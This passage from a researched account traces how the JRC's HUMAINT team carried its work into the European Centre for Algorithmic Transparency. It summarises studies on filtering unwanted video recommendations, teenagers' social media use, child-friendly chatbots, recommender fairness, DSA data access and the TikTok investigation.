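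The Commission then wrote that JRC researchers would build on their "longstanding expertise" in AI, which had already helped it to prepare the AI Act and its Coordinated Plan on AI. It thus officially acknowledged that ECAT drew on earlier JRC work. That work included HUMAINT, AI Watch and projects at other sites, and the Commission did not single out any of them. Its examples were about AI policy, not about inspecting platforms, where the JRC had much less experience.

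A week later, on 25 April, the Commission designated the first 19 very large platforms and search engines. They had four months to meet their new duties and submit their first risk assessments. Pena took over as head of unit on 1 May. He was a systems engineer from the University of Valladolid with 34 years of experience in companies and the Commission, where he had held management posts since 2010. His appointment is clear evidence against treating ECAT as HUMAINT under a new name, since the Commission could have put Gómez in charge. It is weaker evidence about the research, because a manager from elsewhere can still rely on scientists who were there before.

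### HUMAINT's people in the new centre

Gómez was involved in ECAT before it opened. In early 2023 she filled in a form for HackSciArt, a project that offers scientific ideas to artists as inspiration. One question was which colours, sounds and smells suited her subject, algorithmic transparency. In *Transparencia algorítmica*, she suggested white and light, like the logo of the centre "que hemos iniciado" ("that we have started"). She gave HUMAINT as her research group.

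Those three Spanish words are weak evidence. "We" could mean HUMAINT, the JRC or the whole Commission, and she was answering a question about colours. The rest of the form is more useful, because she described "our" algorithmic transparency project there and gave ECAT's website as a resource. The project would study how algorithms affect people in the short and long term and develop ways to audit platforms. She proposed combining an analysis of the algorithm, such as how Twitter recommends tweets, with a study of how those tweets affect the people who read them. The data would come from the platform and from interviews and surveys. HUMAINT had already studied listeners in this way, but without access to Spotify's algorithm. At least for Gómez, ECAT's work continued HUMAINT's and added analysis of the platform's own algorithm.

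Soon after it opened, ECAT met in Seville with an Australian research centre on automated decisions. A photograph in *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency hosts collaborative workshop with ADM+S* (Dela Cruz, 2023) shows Gómez and David Fernández Llorca, another JRC researcher, with the visitors.

Gómez's CPDP biography places the team's work on both the AI Act and the DSA within ECAT. HUMAINT's older policy work therefore seems to have moved into ECAT with the team, even though the Commission had created the centre for the DSA. But the biography describes where the team works now, and doesn't show that the Commission created ECAT because of the team.

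The Commission's own pages describe the two histories separately. According to *About ECAT* (2026), the Commission launched the centre to support enforcement of the DSA and further research into platforms' algorithms. *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, last updated in March 2026, traces the HUMAINT team back to the Centre for Advanced Studies and lists recommender systems among the subjects it still works on, but does not mention ECAT.

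## HUMAINT's research and platform supervision inside ECAT (2023–2026)

HUMAINT kept its name after its researchers began working in the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT). The centre's *ECAT scientists win Best Paper Award at RecSys 2025 in Prague* (2025) credits both ECAT and "the HUMAINT team" for the Joint Research Centre's contributions to a conference. The Joint Research Centre's *Open vacancy for researcher in trustworthy AI* (2026) also uses the project's full title, "human behaviour and machine intelligence", to describe a job.

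In May 2025 the unit had 37 staff from 11 countries at its three sites, according to *Aportación científica a las políticas europeas* (2025), a set of slides by ECAT's head, Pena Fernández. Knowledge4Policy lists the same three roles that the task force planned in 2022: platform investigations, research, and building a network of outside experts.

Pena's slides link several ECAT research topics to specific articles of the DSA. For example, research on social media and mental health comes under Article 28, which protects minors. HUMAINT had already studied similar subjects, but no regulator was waiting to use its results in a case.

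### Limiting unwanted recommendations

Many platforms let users flag a video they don't want, but users can't tell how much difference this makes. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato et al., 2025) presents a filter that works with any recommender system and keeps the average share of unwanted videos below a chosen limit. Gómez, Erasmo Purificato and Cristian Consonni of the JRC wrote the paper with Giovanni De Toni, a visiting scientist at ECAT, and two other researchers in Italy. It won the Best Paper Award at RecSys 2025, the leading academic conference on recommender systems.

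The data came from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. The researchers studied 7,601 people who had flagged at least one video during a month in 2022. They watched an average of 7,417 videos each that month, but 96% flagged fewer than one in a hundred. About 8% saw a video again after flagging it. Users watched flagged videos for about as long as other videos, so a recommender system that optimizes for watch time won't avoid unwanted videos by itself.

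The filter uses a statistical method called conformal risk control, which works as follows:

1. The recommender system gives every video a score for each user, and the filter removes videos that score below a threshold.
2. The researchers take *n* past users whose flags they know, the calibration group. For each user and each possible threshold, they calculate the loss, which is the share of the recommended list that the user flagged.
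3. They choose the lowest threshold at which the group's average loss satisfies the formula below.
4. The recommender system applies that threshold to new users.

**(n / (n + 1)) × average loss + B / (n + 1) ≤ α**

Here α is the limit, such as 5% unwanted videos, and B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 because at worst a user flags the whole list. With 999 calibration users and α = 0.05, the formula becomes 0.999 × average loss + 0.001 ≤ 0.05, so the average loss must be at most 49/999, or about 4.9%.

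This is slightly stricter than 5% because the formula adds the new user and assumes the worst possible loss for that person. If the new user comes from the same population as the calibration group, any of the 1,000 people was equally likely to be the new one, so the new user's expected loss is no higher than this cautious average. Smaller groups need a wider margin. With 99 users, the average loss can be at most 4/99, about 4.0%, and with 19 it must be zero.

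The guarantee covers the average user, not each individual, and assumes that people's tastes stay the same. It also requires that a higher threshold never increases the loss, but this condition can fail. If one video in a list of four is unwanted, the loss is 25%, and removing a harmless video raises it to 33%. De Toni and colleagues mention a standard remedy of using the worst loss at any stricter threshold instead.

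Filtering can also leave a user with nothing to watch. Suppose a recommender system gives video D a score of 5 and videos A, B and C a score of 1, and the user doesn't want D. Any threshold high enough to remove D also removes the other three. De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with videos that the user has already watched for more than a minimum share of their length and did not flag. The minimum matters because users sometimes skip a video the first time and flag it the second.

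They tested the filter on records of 5,657 users and 117,695 videos, using lists of 20 recommendations and four existing recommender models. The average share of unwanted videos stayed at or below the limit with all four models. In a further test with one model, the filter missed its target when the researchers dropped the minimum viewing time. The filter could eliminate unwanted videos completely only by removing or replacing the whole list.

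Replacing videos preserved ranking quality better than removing them, but both approaches lost relevant videos that users had not seen. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency wrote that the method works "without compromising accuracy", which overstates the paper's findings.

Everyone gets the same threshold, and frequent flaggers influence it most, so people who rarely flag anything may lose more videos than necessary. All the results come from old records of one app, so nobody used the filtered feed. The data didn't include Kuaishou's own scores, so the researchers had to train their own models. HUMAINT's music researchers had similarly worked without access to Spotify's algorithm.

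Another problem for platform supervision is that people may want videos that harm them. A teenager who looks for videos about extreme dieting is unlikely to flag them, so the method seems better suited to giving users control than to reducing this kind of systemic risk.

### Social media and teenagers' mental health

In *Social Media Use and adolescents' mental health and well-being*, Sala, Porcaro and Gómez (2024) examined existing reviews of research on people aged 10 to 19. They screened 1,470 publications, read 61 in full and kept 24, which covered 578 separate studies. Nineteen of the publications they rejected at the last stage were of low quality.

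Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found a small positive correlation between social media use and symptoms of depression. In one, the risk of depression was 13% higher for each extra hour of use, and the link was stronger for girls. Other reviews found no significant correlation. Most of the underlying studies measured social media use and mood at the same time, so they can't show whether social media makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers use it more. Most also relied on teenagers' own estimates of their time online.

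Sala and colleagues concluded that platforms should share responsibility with teenagers and their families. The 24 reviews give only limited support for this because they contain little about design features such as infinite scrolling, for which Sala and colleagues drew on other research. They also argued that independent researchers could not study the effects of platform design properly without the companies' data.

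Arianna Sala and Gómez later helped edit *Minors' health and social media* (Beullens, Bozzola and colleagues, 2025), a JRC report by twelve experts from several disciplines.

### A chatbot that tells children it is a machine

In 2023 the team worked with 49 children and 16 adults to study trust in conversational agents, programs that talk with their users. Vinagre and colleagues reported that agents were more trustworthy if they were open about what they were, took account of the child's guardian and adapted their vocabulary to the child's age.

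This is probably the experiment in *Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children* (Escobar Planas, 2024), a doctoral thesis that grew out of HUMAINT and that Gómez co-directed. Escobar Planas compared two voice programs that made up stories with a child. One behaved like an ordinary voice assistant. The other asked for the child's age, sought consent from the child and an adult, and explained that it was a machine with no feelings. She found that this openness helped, but that the program still needed to explain better that it had no will of its own.

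In a separate evaluation, three developers rated both programs on 69 questions based on the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They gave the child-friendly program 66% and the ordinary one 51%. But they were rating their own work, and had designed the child-friendly program to follow guidelines based on the same requirements. Its higher score shows that they applied the guidelines, but is weak evidence that children were safer.

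Escobar Planas's JRC grant ended before she finished her thesis. JRC staff had worried in 2018 about losing temporary colleagues' results in this way.

### Fairness in diffusion recommenders

HUMAINT's earlier question about who bears an algorithm's errors also came up at RecSys 2025, where Purificato presented *How Fair is Your Diffusion Recommender Model?* (Malitesta, Marras and colleagues, 2024). He was the paper's only JRC author. A diffusion recommender adds random noise to the record of a person's choices, learns to reconstruct the original, and then uses this training to predict what else the person might like.

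Malitesta and colleagues tested an early model of this kind, DiffRec, and a lighter version, L-DiffRec, against nine other recommender systems. They used one dataset of films and another of places people had visited in Tokyo. They measured whether men and women got equally good recommendations, and how often each system suggested items outside the most popular 20%.

DiffRec ranked films more accurately than any other system, but only 6.2% of its suggestions were less popular films, compared with 13.7% for the best system on this measure. Its gap in suggestion quality between men and women was also among the larger gaps. L-DiffRec suggested less popular items more often than DiffRec in both datasets. For places in Tokyo, it almost removed the gap between men and women in how well the suggestions were ranked (0.02 percentage points, against 0.22 for DiffRec), but the gap in how many relevant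 places it found fell only from 0.80 to 0.61.

Malitesta and colleagues concluded that careful design can solve the problem, but their results are more mixed. For films, one measure of the difference between men and women was larger with L-DiffRec than with DiffRec (2.25 percentage points against 2.03). *FairDiff* (2026) provides other evidence that the bias towards popular items can be reduced. Its method made three other diffusion recommenders better at suggesting little-known items without making them worse at suggesting popular ones.

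### Access to platforms' data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to some of the data that HUMAINT had lacked. They ask the platform directly for public data. According to Vinagre and colleagues, they apply for private data through a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the DSA. The coordinator checks that the applicants belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests in the work and can keep the data secure. It then sends the request to the platform, which can ask for changes. The research must concern systemic risks, and the results must be free to read.

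The Commission had to set out the technical details in a delegated act, a more specific law adopted under the DSA. ECAT's staff studied what access researchers already had, looked for likely bottlenecks and suggested technical solutions. Pena Fernández lists this act as one of three that ECAT supported. This work also covered how to count a platform's users, which determines whether the platform qualifies as very large.

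The act on data access, which the Commission adopted in July 2025, took effect on 29 October. A month earlier, ECAT researchers and Silvia Merisio of DG CONNECT gave a four-hour tutorial at RecSys, where participants practised writing a data request.

This is the best-documented case of HUMAINT's researchers helping to put the DSA into practice. Gómez helped present ECAT's work on the act in 2024 and contributed to the tutorial. Her team had also experienced the problem in its own research, and De Toni and colleagues suggested using Article 40 to test their filter on other platforms. But the work belonged to ECAT as a whole, and it is unclear how much of the technical advice came from HUMAINT.

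### The TikTok case

ECAT's role in individual investigations is harder to trace. Pena's slides list formal proceedings involving Meta, TikTok, AliExpress and Temu among ECAT's contributions to the DSA, but do not describe what its staff did in any of them.

Of these, the TikTok investigation that the Commission opened on 19 February 2024 is especially close to HUMAINT's research. According to IT-Online, it covers the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender systems, in which a user sees more and more of the same kind of content. It also covers children who see unsuitable content because they have given a false age, and researchers' access to public data. The Commission issued preliminary findings on data access in October 2025, according to *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, a summary of the case by the law firm Schjødt.

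On 6 February 2026 the Commission published its preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design, which Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) calls an important step in the case. The Commission found that TikTok's tools for limiting screen time did not seem to work, and it wanted the company to phase out infinite scrolling, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system (Commission text in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *European Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). The findings did not decide the outcome. TikTok called them "categorically false" and promised to challenge them (Computer Weekly, *European Commission TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*).

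Sala and colleagues had discussed infinite scrolling two years earlier, so their review may have helped the investigators, but there is no direct evidence that it did. On this point their review drew on published research that DG CONNECT could have read directly. Pena did credit ECAT with work on TikTok, but that was nine months before these findings came out.

### Capacity and independence

Amnesty International (2026) welcomed the TikTok findings as "overdue" and urged the Commission to show that it was "willing and capable of enforcing" the DSA. The findings on addictive design had taken almost two years. Amnesty was criticising the Commission rather than ECAT, but the Commission relies partly on ECAT to investigate algorithms.

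In May 2025 the Commission supervised 25 very large platforms and search engines, so ECAT had about one and a half people for each. Fewer were available for investigations, because the same people also did research and worked on the AI Act, including its technical standards. Pena's slides quote a promise from the 2025 World Economic Forum to strengthen ECAT's capabilities, but include no figures.

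ECAT isn't independent of the Commission, which opens the cases, decides them and can fine the companies. JRC researchers have some freedom to publish, and the papers on unwanted recommendations and diffusion models both carry a notice that the views are the authors' own, not the Commission's official position. This freedom doesn't extend to the analysis investigators do for DG CONNECT, which serves the Commission's case. Outside researchers who get platform data under Article 40 could check both the platforms and the Commission's conclusions more independently.

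### Research priorities in 2026

In March 2026, the Joint Research Centre advertised a research job in Seville that combined HUMAINT's established subjects with generative AI. The researcher would work on recommender systems, large language models and the protection of minors. The work would include studies of a system's users and "red-teaming", or deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. Candidates needed experience of evaluating AI, but not of investigating companies.

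ECAT also chose generative AI as the main theme of its third annual research workshop, scheduled for 25 November 2026 in Seville. In its call for contributions, *ECAT Research Workshop 2026* (2026), ECAT asked how generative AI might reduce or worsen online addiction or exposure to harmful content, and what happens to the risks of a recommender system when generative AI personalises its suggestions. It gave priority to research that used the DSA's transparency rules, including data access under Article 40, and planned for about 90 participants.

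The JRC's research on children and chatbots has also moved on from storytelling. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency lists a new study of how adolescents and young people across the EU use AI chatbots for emotional support and life advice, and how much they trust them.
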